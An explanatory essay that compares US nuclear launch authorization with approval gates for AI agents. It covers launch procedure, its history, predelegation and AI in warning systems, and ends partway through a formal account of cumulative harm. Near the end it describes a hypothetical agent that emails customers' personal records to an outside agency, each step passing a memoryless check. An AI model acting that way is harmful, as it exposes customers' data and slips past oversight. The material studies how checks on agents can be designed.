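# Where to require approval when AI agent harm builds up step by step, compared with nuclear launch authorization

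## What is a nuclear launch authorization, and what is an AI agent step?

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the order reaches the launch crews through one codified procedure. A nuclear launch authorization is that order, and it permits an act that everyone involved can name in advance. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. It can cause harm through a series of small actions, none of which looks wrong alone. Nuclear command procedure already sets the point where approval is required, whereas anyone who wants human approval during an agent's work has to choose that point.

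### The agent's loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by running it inside a program, often called a scaffold or harness. The program sends the model a goal, a list of the tools it may use and a record of everything so far. The model's output may include a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as which file to open or which address to write to. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back to the model for its next response. This repeats until the model writes a final answer, the program reaches a time or spending limit, or a person stops it.

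A "step" in an agent's work is one tool call, a request that the program carries out so the agent can act through software, such as by reading a file, running code or sending an email. The trajectory is the ordered record of all the agent's actions and their results in one task.

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its online shop charges some customers twice. The agent searches the code, reads four files, runs a query on the orders database, changes eleven lines of code, runs the tests, sees two fail, reverts three of those lines and emails the engineer who wrote the payment module. No one, including the agent, planned these steps in advance. It ran the query because of something it read in the third file, and it would have taken other steps from there if the file's contents had been different.

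An approval gate is a point at which work stops until an authorized person or rule allows it to continue. For an agent, the natural place for a gate is between the model's request and its execution, because the model can act only through the program. The program can hold the request and show it to a person, or it can apply a rule, such as letting the agent read any file but requiring a person's approval for refunds. If the request is refused, the program adds the refusal to the record as another result, and the model chooses something else to do. The task continues after a refusal, so the agent's next request may pursue the same goal in a different way.

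None of this is hard to build, but it is hard to choose which requests should require approval. The nuclear case is useful because its designers had an unusually easy version of that choice.

### The launch procedure

Officials make many of the decisions behind a nuclear launch long before any crisis. *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 report by Knight-Boyle for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the process. The president signs guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more detailed instructions. Planners then pick targets and match weapons to them, while lawyers check the results against the law of armed conflict. The result is a set of ready-made strike options called the "Black Book". Planners at Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces,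 continually revise these options. For example, if Russia dismantles some missile silos under a treaty, they remove those silos from the planned strike.

A military aide carries the book near the president at all times in a briefcase of about 40 pounds, known as the "football". Knight-Boyle writes that the briefcase also holds secure communications equipment, but a photo caption in a 2018 article by Bruce Blair, a researcher at Princeton, contradicts this. Jimmy Carter complained that the original war plans were too dense for a quick decision, so the military condensed them into what a former aide to Bill Clinton compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president can reject every option on the menu and ask for a new one. Planners can put together a small new strike fairly quickly, but in a crisis they would not have time to build one with hundreds of weapons and new objectives.

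The procedure developed into its current form to allow a response to a surprise missile attack. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes that scenario minute by minute. Blair, a critic of the system, co-founded Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons.

| Minutes after a Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot plumes of the missiles |
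| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call in advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options |
| 10 to 17 | Ground radars confirm the attack; the president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president names an option and proves his or her identity |
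| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon war room writes and transmits the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order, and missile crews unlock their missiles and send launch signals |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on the United States |
| 35 to 40 | Submarines begin to launch |

Warning comes first from satellites that detect heat, then from radars that track objects in flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the two are paired because an assessment should draw on independent sources that work on different physical principles, so that a fault in one is unlikely to turn up in the other. But the president's briefing comes at minute nine or ten, before the radars have confirmed anything, and a president in a hurry could launch on the satellites' evidence alone.

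The first meeting is an emergency conference, by telephone or video. General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told Knight-Boyle that junior officers and advisers normally try to confirm what is happening, then bring in more senior people, and the president joins last. In a massive surprise attack, the officers would connect the president at once. Other advisers may be absent. According to Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, alerts during exercises and real missile firings over the previous decade often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined. Advisers who do join have no vote, and in Blair's account they listen in silence unless the president asks for their views.

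Once the president wants to discuss strike options, the officer in charge of the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room, turns the meeting into a nuclear decision conference to select, authenticate and pass on an order. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2021 memorandum in which General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described his role in the conference. He would help authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed". He wrote that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command.

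The president then has to prove their identity with a code on a plastic card called the "biscuit". A machine at the National Security Agency generates a new code each day. The code confirms to the war room that the person on the line is the president. Unlike "the nuclear codes" in films, it does not launch weapons.

The war room's staff now convert the choice into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted order reportedly only about 150 characters long. It contains the strike plan's number, the launch time, codes for verifying the message and codes that unlock the weapons. The crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message.

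On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer open another safe for the key that fires the missiles, and the launch reportedly needs four people. On land, a squadron of 50 missiles has five launch crews of two officers each. Each crew enters the plan number, unlocks the missiles and turns its keys together at the set time, which casts one vote to launch. Two votes are enough, so four of the five crews would have to withhold their votes to stop the launch.

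Knight-Boyle puts the time from order to launch at as little as two minutes for land-based missiles and about fifteen minutes for submarines. Lewis's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* puts it at twelve minutes for submarines. Bombers take far longer, at eight hours or more from American bases.

Estimates of how long the president has to decide vary with what is subtracted from a missile flight time of about 30 minutes. The Congressional Research Service reports analysts' estimates of less than ten minutes, the usual figure. Blair's table leaves seven minutes. In his 2018 article, he describes exercises that press the president to decide in six minutes or less, after a briefing that may be as short as 30 seconds. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security nonprofit, estimates two or three minutes at best. Missiles from a submarine near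 the coast could halve the flight time, leaving even less time to decide. These figures apply only if American missiles must launch before Russian ones land. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the president may instead respond after the attack, since enough of the American force would survive to strike back.

### Where the rule came from

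The rule that only the president may decide to use nuclear weapons began on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, told the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, that a third bomb would be ready for use after 17 or 18 August. Marshall replied the same day, in a handwritten note, that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". The earlier order to bomb Hiroshima had gone out with the approval of the secretary of war and Marshall.

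President Harry Truman told his cabinet that the atomic bombing would stop while Japan considered surrender. His commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible. A review for the Society for U.S. Intellectual History describes the historian Alex Wellerstein's view that the Nagasaki bomb seems to have surprised Truman, and that it ended his willingness to let the military run the operation.

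Marshall's note dealt with one bomb and one enemy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further and transferred the weapons from the army to a civilian commission, which would deliver them to the armed forces only on the president's order. The bombs had no locks then, so custody was the only physical control. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948 and the Pentagon pressed to have the bombs back, Truman told his defense secretary that he did not intend to let "some dashing lieutenant colonel" choose when to drop one. On 16 September 1948 the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of NSC-30, a paper on atomic warfare, under which the decision to use atomic weapons in war "is to be made by the Chief Executive".

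Presidential control was originally meant to restrain the use of nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle quotes William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and Tom Collina as saying that the original reason for it "had nothing to do with the need to use them quickly". The argument for it today is largely about speed, since one person can answer a missile attack in minutes and a committee cannot. This purpose conflicts with the original one.

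The legal basis for the president's authority is also a little weaker than its reputation suggests. The Congressional Research Service treats the authority as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, while Knight-Boyle calls it mostly a tradition of policy that the role legally supports. Presidents have certainly treated it as theirs to delegate, and during the Cold War several gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in stated emergencies. The military added the locks long after the rule was made. According to Blair, it fitted them to bombers in 1970, to silo-based missiles in 1977 and to submarines only in 1997, nearly half a century after NSC-30.

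### Why one gate can hold

Several properties of nuclear weapons make it practical to stop everything at a single point. An agent's tool calls have few of them.

Everyone in the nuclear launch chain knows what counts as a launch. Firing a nuclear missile is unlike anything else a missile crew does, and planners have fixed the targets and the sequence beforehand, so no officer has to work out from the circumstances whether turning a particular key amounts to using a nuclear weapon. The significance of an AI agent's tool call does depend on the circumstances. Deleting a folder may be routine cleanup, or it may destroy the only copy of a company's accounts, and the two requests can differ by only one word.

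Nuclear weapons are also few enough to count, and they are kept locked. The United States has nearly four thousand in its stockpile. A few command centers hold the unlock codes, and a two-person rule prevents any individual other than the president from having sole control. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2017 that sensors inside the warhead also block a nuclear explosion unless the weapon has gone through the exact sequence of spin, gravity and change in altitude that real use would involve. By contrast, the tools an AI agent could use to do harm are mostly the ones it needs for ordinary work. For example, it could leak a document from the same email account it uses to answer customers, and it usually has the password from the start.

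Nothing launches without an order. "This is a system controlled by human beings", Kehler told the same hearing (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). Feaver added that engineers could have built a launch system without people decades ago, but that every generation of leaders had thought the idea foolhardy. Congress has since made the point policy in its defense act for fiscal year 2025, which states that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. Missile targeting follows the same logic, with missiles aimed at open ocean in peacetime.

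If silence means no launch, an enemy could disarm the country by cutting the president off from the forces, without hitting most of its weapons. Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma: the weapons must always work when the president orders it and never otherwise, and improving one tends to weaken the other. The flying command posts and duplicate radio links exist because of this dilemma. An AI agent normally has the opposite default. The program keeps feeding results back to the model and the model keeps requesting the next action, so the work continues if the humans say nothing.

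Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so the approver has never had a queue of launch requests to review. Blair notes that early-warning crews examine missile events every day and must judge within three minutes whether North America is under attack. They pass hardly any of these events up the chain. Even the close calls of the Cold War were never reported to the president, though ambiguous launches have been several times since. Launch approval can remain a rare and solemn decision because other people screen out nearly everything first. That rarity also causes problems, since crews see launch orders mostly in exercises. Blair wrote that he personally knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

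Finally, no one can disarm or recall a missile in flight, so the last useful moment for approval is clearly before launch. For bombers, that moment comes hours later. Kehler (2017), in *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler*, wrote that the president keeps the ability to terminate nuclear operations, and a plane eight hours from its target leaves time to do so. An agent's trajectory mixes, in no particular order, actions that someone can reverse in a second, such as an edit to a file with a saved earlier version, and actions that no one can reverse, such as an email to a stranger.

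### A genuine order and a wise one

Authorization is permission from someone entitled to give it, while authentication only checks that the permission is real. The launch procedure includes many authentication checks, which are easy to mistake for a series of people agreeing that the strike should go ahead.

The president's code card, known as the biscuit, shows the war room that the speaker is the president. Separate codes in the launch message show the crews that a command center sent it. Officers at the command center are the link between these two proofs. Blair stresses that the command centers hold all the codes in the launch order and the president holds none of them, so a crew that finds a match assumes the order began with the president but has no way to check.

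The crews also cannot tell whether the order makes sense. Knight-Boyle observes that launch officers in an underground bunker would have practically no idea why the order had come, or whether enemy missiles were already on the way. They have no basis for judging whether it is lawful, and Feaver said the working presumption is that orders arriving through the chain of command are legal. "Vote" is a poor name for what the five crews do, since they decide only whether they have a valid message. The threshold of two makes it more likely that the missiles will launch even if some crews are dead, out of contact or unwilling. The closest thing to a plausibility test at this level is on the submarines, which Blair says would surface to confirm an order that came without any earlier rise in alert.

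The same gap exists in ordinary software. When an agent tries to delete a database table, the database checks that the agent's access key is valid. A valid key shows that somebody once gave the agent access, but not that anybody wanted this table deleted.

In the nuclear case, the president alone judges whether a strike is wise. Neither the military nor Congress has to agree, and neither can overrule the order. Senator Tom Udall remarked at the 2017 hearing that the two-person rule covers everyone in the nuclear chain of command except the person at the top. Military officers must refuse an illegal order, but a legal order can still be a terrible idea. Under the law of armed conflict, an attack must be necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military aim.

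Feaver distinguished for the senators between the military waking the president and the president waking the military. When the military calls to warn of an attack, the president has minutes at most, and Feaver expected the system to carry out whatever the president ordered. When the president makes the call, there is no such time limit, and the order needs the cooperation of many people who will want to know what is going on.

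Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would first have applied the wording of American policy, asking whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were involved. Before joining the conversation with the president, he would have called his operations center to find out what was happening and why the president was waking him to talk about nuclear weapons. If a crisis explained the call, the system had ways to give the president what he wanted. Otherwise, the officer's job was to raise a hand, "and not say 'no'", but to say that the military needed more information. At the hearing, he had told senators he would have said "I have a question about this", and then "I am not ready to proceed."

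Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen after that. Kehler said he did not know exactly, because nobody has ever been in that situation. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, supposed that the president would tell the secretary of defense to order the commander to comply and, if that failed, would replace the secretary or the commander. McKeon thought the country would by then be in a constitutional crisis.

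Experts disagree about how well these questions work as a safeguard. Kehler found it implausible that senior officers would simply say "You got it, boss", though he granted that it was possible in theory. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Blair was less reassured, because the war room normally sends the order straight to the crews. The head of Strategic Command would receive it at the same moment they did, and a countermanding message would almost certainly arrive too late. The generals had also promised to resist only an illegal order, so their promise did not cover a legal order that would be disastrous.

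Blair's objection holds only if the president goes directly to the war room and the officers there ask no questions, and Kehler and Knight-Boyle both expect them to ask. The check therefore depends on whoever is on duty. A one-star general or admiral heads the war room, but according to Blair the ranking officer on an ordinary shift is a colonel. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, thought an unprovoked order on a quiet day was very unlikely to succeed. He worried more about a president who behaves erratically during a war, when everyone on the line already knows why nuclear weapons are being discussed, and he saw little protection against that.

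A 2017 proposal by the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would separate the two kinds of check more clearly. It would require two more officials to verify any order to use nuclear weapons first. The secretary of defense would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal, but neither would judge whether the strike was a good idea.

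## Is a nuclear launch really a single decision?

No president signed the order to bomb Hiroshima. The rule that only the president may order a nuclear strike came after both atomic attacks on Japan, and other people have shared in the decision ever since. Presidents have delegated their authority to generals, and planners and analysts settle much of the decision before a president hears that one is needed.

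### The Hiroshima order

On 22 July 1945 General Marshall told his deputy Thomas Handy to prepare a directive on the use of the atomic bomb. General Groves wrote the draft, and Handy cabled it to Marshall on 24 July. The next day Marshall replied that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had approved it unchanged. Handy then sent it to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific. The directive cited the approval of Stimson and Marshall, but not the president's.

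The order also did not fix the exact targets or dates. Spaatz's bombers were to drop the first bomb on one of four cities as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed visual bombing. They were to drop more bombs on the listed cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff", so bombing Nagasaki required no second order. On 9 August the crew found their primary target, Kokura, hidden by cloud and smoke, and flew on to Nagasaki.

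President Harry Truman had little part in this. Knight-Boyle quotes a letter of 31 July in which Stimson told Truman he had learned only the day before that the bomb might be dropped as early as 1 August. Truman heard about Hiroshima at lunch on the ship home from Europe. Britain had a more formal part in the decision than he did, because a 1943 agreement barred the United States and Britain from using the bomb on a third country without each other's consent. Britain gave its consent in early July.

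Groves wrote in his 1962 memoir that Truman's role was "one of noninterference", and that he had made "a decision not to upset the existing plans". Truman's first full briefing, on 25 April 1945, shows what Groves meant. Less than two weeks into his presidency, Truman read a memo in which Groves assumed the army would use the bomb once it was ready. Groves named Japan as the target and reported that the first crews were about to leave for their overseas base. Nobody asked Truman whether to go ahead, and the work would continue unless he stopped it.

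Truman, however, insisted in his memoir that the final decision had been his. He and Groves both had reasons to tell the story as they did, but the documents fit Groves's version better. Knight-Boyle adds that this does not excuse Truman, who could have prevented the bombings and chose not to. Until Marshall's note of 10 August created an approval gate, Truman could veto the operation, but it did not have to stop and wait for him.

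### Permission in advance

Eleven years later, President Dwight Eisenhower began delegating some of that authority. By the mid-1950s the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, and the United States had almost no early warning and no quick way to get an order from the president to the forces. In February 1956 Eisenhower asked his National Security Council to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack, and suggested that the commander would use every weapon he had.

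On 19 April 1956 Eisenhower approved the first policy of predelegation, in which a president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. The policy allowed air defense forces to use them against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved much broader instructions, which let certain commanders order nuclear strikes in response to a major attack if they could not reach the president or had no time to.

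Predelegation splits the decision in two. The president sets a rule, perhaps years ahead, and a commander in the field later judges whether the facts satisfy it, including whether an attack is "major" and whether there is really no time to call Washington. McGeorge Bundy, President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate facing "a substantial Russian military action" could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Kennedy still left the predelegation instructions in place.

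Another set of standing orders, code-named Furtherance, left even less to judgment. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, U.S. forces were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. At a meeting in October 1968, President Lyndon Johnson's senior security advisers all recommended changing the orders. Johnson removed parts of the automatic response and instructed commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

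The rest of the advance authority took decades to disappear. Until 1992 the head of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, could use low-yield nuclear weapons to defend either country, under severe restrictions and only after repeated attempts to reach the civilian leadership. Submarine crews who had lost contact with that leadership could still physically launch until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded locks to their missiles. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications also helped, because a president who can be reached in minutes has less need to give permission in advance.

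For 36 years, generals could use nuclear weapons without asking the president, despite the president's "sole authority". Outsiders cannot fully check that this has ended, because much of the record is still secret. The arrangement might also return during a war. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast conversation, the former White House official Chris McGuire insisted that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, he said, "all bets are off", and he was sure that leaders would delegate decisions.

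Other nuclear states divide the decision differently. In Britain, each new prime minister handwrites a "letter of last resort" to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, who opens it only if an attack has destroyed the government. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, the choices include retaliating, not retaliating, and leaving it to the commander's judgment. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread. The letters are a form of predelegation, and a prime minister who picks the last of these options passes the whole decision to a naval officer. The crew can fire without a code from shore.

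Russia inherited a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", from the Soviet Union. McGuire describes it as automated, and thinks leaders in Moscow wanted it because they did not trust their people to carry out a launch order. But according to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders switch the system on in a crisis. If sensors then detect nuclear explosions and the links to the leadership fail, a few officers in a deep bunker decide whether to send the launch order. If Hoffman is right, even the most automated launch system any country is known to have built leaves the last step to people.

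### What others settle first

Even after the United States took back its commanders' advance authority, the president did not control the whole choice. Planners build the options in the "Black Book" from presidential guidance, and a new president may keep a predecessor's. When Knight-Boyle wrote in 2025, the latest guidance was President Joe Biden's, from 2024. In a crisis then, Donald Trump would presumably have chosen among strikes designed to meet Biden's objectives.

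Much also depends on which scenarios the planners anticipated. Kehler worried about this, so at Strategic Command he sometimes had his staff work through scenarios outside their planning guidance. He was thinking of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which he blamed partly on a "comfort in planning for things that we thought were going to happen".

Warning officers also decide whether the president hears about an event at all. In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system signalled that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, judged the alarm false and reported it as a malfunction, so Soviet leaders did not have to decide whether to retaliate.

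A single presidential order can also set off hundreds of separate strikes. Pranay Vaddi, a former National Security Council official who took part in the same conversation as McGuire, imagined a president about thirty years in the future giving "blanket approval" to an option that autonomous weapons then carry out, with nobody approving each target. The United States has no such autonomy in its nuclear delivery systems today, but a president who approves a large strike plan already approves many attacks without considering each one.

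### AI upstream of the choice

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, describes the launch decision as the end of a long process that draws on many connected systems. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications. Far more systems outside the formal nuclear network feed information into it, including ordinary intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and the software that analysts use to write reports. Most public argument about AI and nuclear weapons concerns a machine that decides to launch, which Shanahan thinks is the easier problem.

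AI in these neighboring systems could influence a president's choice without anyone in the room knowing that AI was involved. Suppose an image-recognition model labels some trucks in a forest as mobile missile launchers. An analyst's language model includes the label in a summary, which reads as though launchers are leaving their bases. A commander mentions the movement in a briefing. Hours later, a warning team looking at an ambiguous radar track remembers the briefing and reports more confidence in an attack than the radar alone would justify. Each person has acted reasonably, and the president hears only the final assessment.

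Shanahan expects such errors to get worse because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which grows under stress and time pressure. He also expects the number of connections between systems to make them worse, since a small error in one system can become a large error several systems later. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to map where AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions.

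Shanahan does not give a case where this has happened, and he accepts that some of the effects may differ little from those of older technology. Petrov's satellites produced a false alarm without any machine learning. When Shanahan wrote in September 2025, he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal nuclear command system. On the other side, McGuire argues that AI "has to be throughout" the American system because it will improve early warning, and Vaddi points out that faster detection could give the president more time to think. Even if both are right about the benefits, Shanahan could still be right about the risk, because people stop checking a system that is usually more accurate.

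In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that a promise to keep a human in the decision is a poor guide to how likely an accident is, because the human may be acting on false information. They want governments to agree instead on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, for example less than 1 in 10,000,000 per year. They borrow the idea from civil nuclear power. By 1986, American regulators had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation.

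To check a command system against the ceiling, analysts would draw an event tree. It starts with something going wrong, such as an AI system inventing a threat, and branches at each safeguard that might catch the error. The yearly risk from that starting point is how often the error occurs, multiplied by the chance that each safeguard in turn fails. Take some invented figures:

- The AI system reports a threat that does not exist once every ten years.
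- Backup systems miss the error 1 time in 100.
- Human operators who check the source data miss it 1 time in 100.
- Leaders who receive the false warning launch 1 time in 100.

Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000,000 per year, so a single kind of error uses up the whole allowance. The result also depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail independently. If the operators check the warning against a second display that draws on the same faulty data, they might miss the error half the time. The risk would then rise to 1 in 200,000 per year, fifty times the allowance, with the same number of humans in the loop.

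The proposal is weak because nobody knows the real figures. Reactor engineers can test valves and count failures, but there have been no accidental nuclear launches to count. Even if the true risk were 1 in 100 per year, the chance of getting through eighty years without one would be about 45 percent, so a clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. Saltini and Pan admit that the method handles human and organizational failures poorly, and that governments may be unable to calculate the risk with any confidence. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. That seems right, although a government could also use a made-up number to reassure itself.

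### Small steps toward war

A country can also approach nuclear war through a series of moves that each look too minor to fight over. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "salami tactics" in *Arms and Influence* (1966), after the way one can eat a whole sausage in thin slices. His example is a child told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades about without going deeper, then goes a little deeper. Each step differs little from what his parents had just allowed, and before long they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

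An adversary can get around a threat of war in the same way. If a government has promised to fight over an invasion, its opponent can begin with an intrusion too small to count as one and add to it gradually. At each step, the defender must either start a war over something trivial or let it pass. Letting it pass makes the next step harder to resist, because the defender has already accepted one much like it.

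Schelling thought some limits in war were easier to keep than others. "No gas" is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" leads to arguments about how much, where and against whom. He reasoned the same way about nuclear weapons. There is no obvious stopping place between one small nuclear weapon and several larger ones, but everyone can tell whether a country has used any.

In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the political scientist Paul Bracken described how escalation could happen without anyone intending it. He argued that American and Soviet warning systems had become so sensitive that each side's forces reacted to the other's. If one side dispersed its bombers as a precaution, the other would detect this and raise its own alert to avoid being caught on the ground. The first side would then take that alert as evidence that it had been right to worry. Bracken compared the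 danger to the summer of 1914, when the European powers mobilized their armies in response to one another.

An alert also moves weapons out of storage and gives commanders freedom to act in case an attack cuts them off. Bracken suggested that in a full alert the central leadership would act more as a safety catch than a trigger, holding back many people who were ready to fire. By then, dozens of apparently sensible orders, some of them given by the other side, would have created the conditions under which a president had to decide.

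### What governments have promised

Official promises of human control cover only parts of this process. The broadest American promise, though not the newest, is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy. It committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends this commitment to the warnings and assessments that worry Shanahan. Britain and France adopted similar wording that year. McGuire recalled that when he suggested a commitment on AI in 2021, Pentagon officials found the idea strange.

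On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and the Chinese president Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time the two countries had said so together. Their statement dropped all wording about informing the decision, so a human could base the decision on an assessment written entirely by machines without violating the statement. It is also not binding. Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, said he would not even call it an agreement, only the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting.

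Congress wrote in its defense act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise "positive human actions". Vaddi thinks this goes beyond the statement with China because it covers the people who execute an order as well as the person who gives it. If a president left some choices to a regional commander, that commander would have to be involved too. The wording is still a statement of what "should" happen, and it leaves room for AI to combine sensor data and intelligence, which Congress encouraged.

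Talks between Washington and Beijing widened in late 2026 but became less precise about nuclear weapons. In their accounts of the September meeting between Trump and Xi, China declared that "AI must be kept under human control", while the United States announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement. It treats them as confidence-building measures, meant to reduce misunderstanding between rivals, rather than arms control. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both leaders should quickly hear of any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

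According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the dialogue had begun by 11 November, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected it to include an exchange of practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

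This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it requires less of the human. An officer who glances at a screen and presses a button could count as "involved", while the 2024 wording at least requires control over the decision. It is also unclear how much the two leaders agreed on. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. The Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only a general remark by Xi that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control".

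The leaders and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, did address nuclear weapons in writing that day. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it does not mention AI. The 2024 Lima sentence therefore remains the most specific statement that both Washington and Beijing have made in writing about AI and the decision to use nuclear weapons.

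### The last step

A single approval gate may still be in the right place, even though all this makes it hard to describe a nuclear launch as a single decision. A missile leaves its silo only if someone sends a valid launch order and crews act on it. Target lists, satellite detections of heat and weeks of crisis may lead up to that order, but none of them launches a missile by itself. Officials know years in advance what the order will look like, and they can withhold it however many steps came before.

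A launch order would have to be the same kind of message, with the same kinds of codes, whether it followed a surprise attack, a misread radar track or a slow slide into war. So nobody has to understand everything that led up to the order before stopping there. A president who distrusts a warning can withhold the order without working out which sensor, analyst or AI model got it wrong.

The history supports this reply better than it first appears to. Truman's part in Hiroshima was small because nobody had required his approval at the last step. Marshall then required it in one handwritten sentence, without undoing any of the earlier planning. Predelegation gave others authority over the last step, and later presidents took it back by rewriting the instructions and installing locks. Shanahan, who has done much to draw attention to the earlier steps, still calls the automation of launch authority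 "relatively easy to proscribe". Schelling's argument also supports the reply, because an opponent can divide the approach to nuclear war into very small steps, but the first nuclear explosion is hard to pass off as just another step.

Requiring the president's order has a serious limit, because a president misled by a false warning would still give a genuine order. Withholding the order can also seem very dangerous, particularly if advisers believe the land-based missiles will be destroyed within minutes. Saltini and Pan are right that a human at the last step does not by itself make an accident unlikely. But the president can still refuse to launch, and can still order a response after an attack. An earlier error cannot cause a launch without the president's order, so there is always one more chance to catch it.

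The gate can work because a launch has a chokepoint that every route to the harm must cross. It would work just as well if a thousand people shared in the decision. An AI agent that leaks a customer list, empties an account or deletes a company's records may have no such chokepoint, because it can do each of these in several ways.

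## How can an agent cause harm when each step looks acceptable?

Suppose a company asks an agent to summarize its customer feedback and share the summary with the people redesigning its online shop, some of whom work for an outside design agency. The agent finds the feedback in a database and reads the records, which also contain customers' names, home addresses and order histories. It saves the records to a working file to sort them by topic, then emails that file to the agency. The agency now has the personal details of several thousand customers, though it needed only a page of conclusions.

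Someone reviewing these steps one at a time would have had a reason to approve each. The agent had to read the feedback to summarize it, and saving material to a working file is routine. The company had asked for an email to the agency, whose address was on the project's contact list. The request to send the email listed a recipient and a file, and neither looked wrong.

### A definition of cumulative harm

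The example comes, with some added detail, from *SAFETYDRIFT*, by Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), which also defines the problem formally. Write a trajectory as

τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T),

where a_t is the agent's action at step t and o_t is the result. Before each action, a check decides whether it is safe, given some information c_t about the circumstances. There is also a safety condition for the trajectory as a whole, such as "no customer's personal details leave the company". Cumulative harm occurs when

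safe(a_t | c_t) = true for every step t, but τ violates the safety condition.

In the example, a₁ reads the records, a₂ saves them and a₃ emails the file. All three steps pass the check, but a₃ breaks the condition.

Whether a case counts as cumulative harm under this definition depends heavily on c_t, as well as on what the agent did. The email passes a check that receives only an address and a file name, but it might fail one that also receives a list of everything the agent has read. At one extreme, a memoryless check judges an action without any knowledge of earlier ones. A history-based check also considers what the agent has already done.

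### Why a check needs memory

A short proof shows that no memoryless check can handle the feedback example. The proof uses two requests whose exact wording is fixed. The "read" request copies the customer records into the working file, and the "send" request emails that file to the agency. At the start, the file contains only a blank feedback form.

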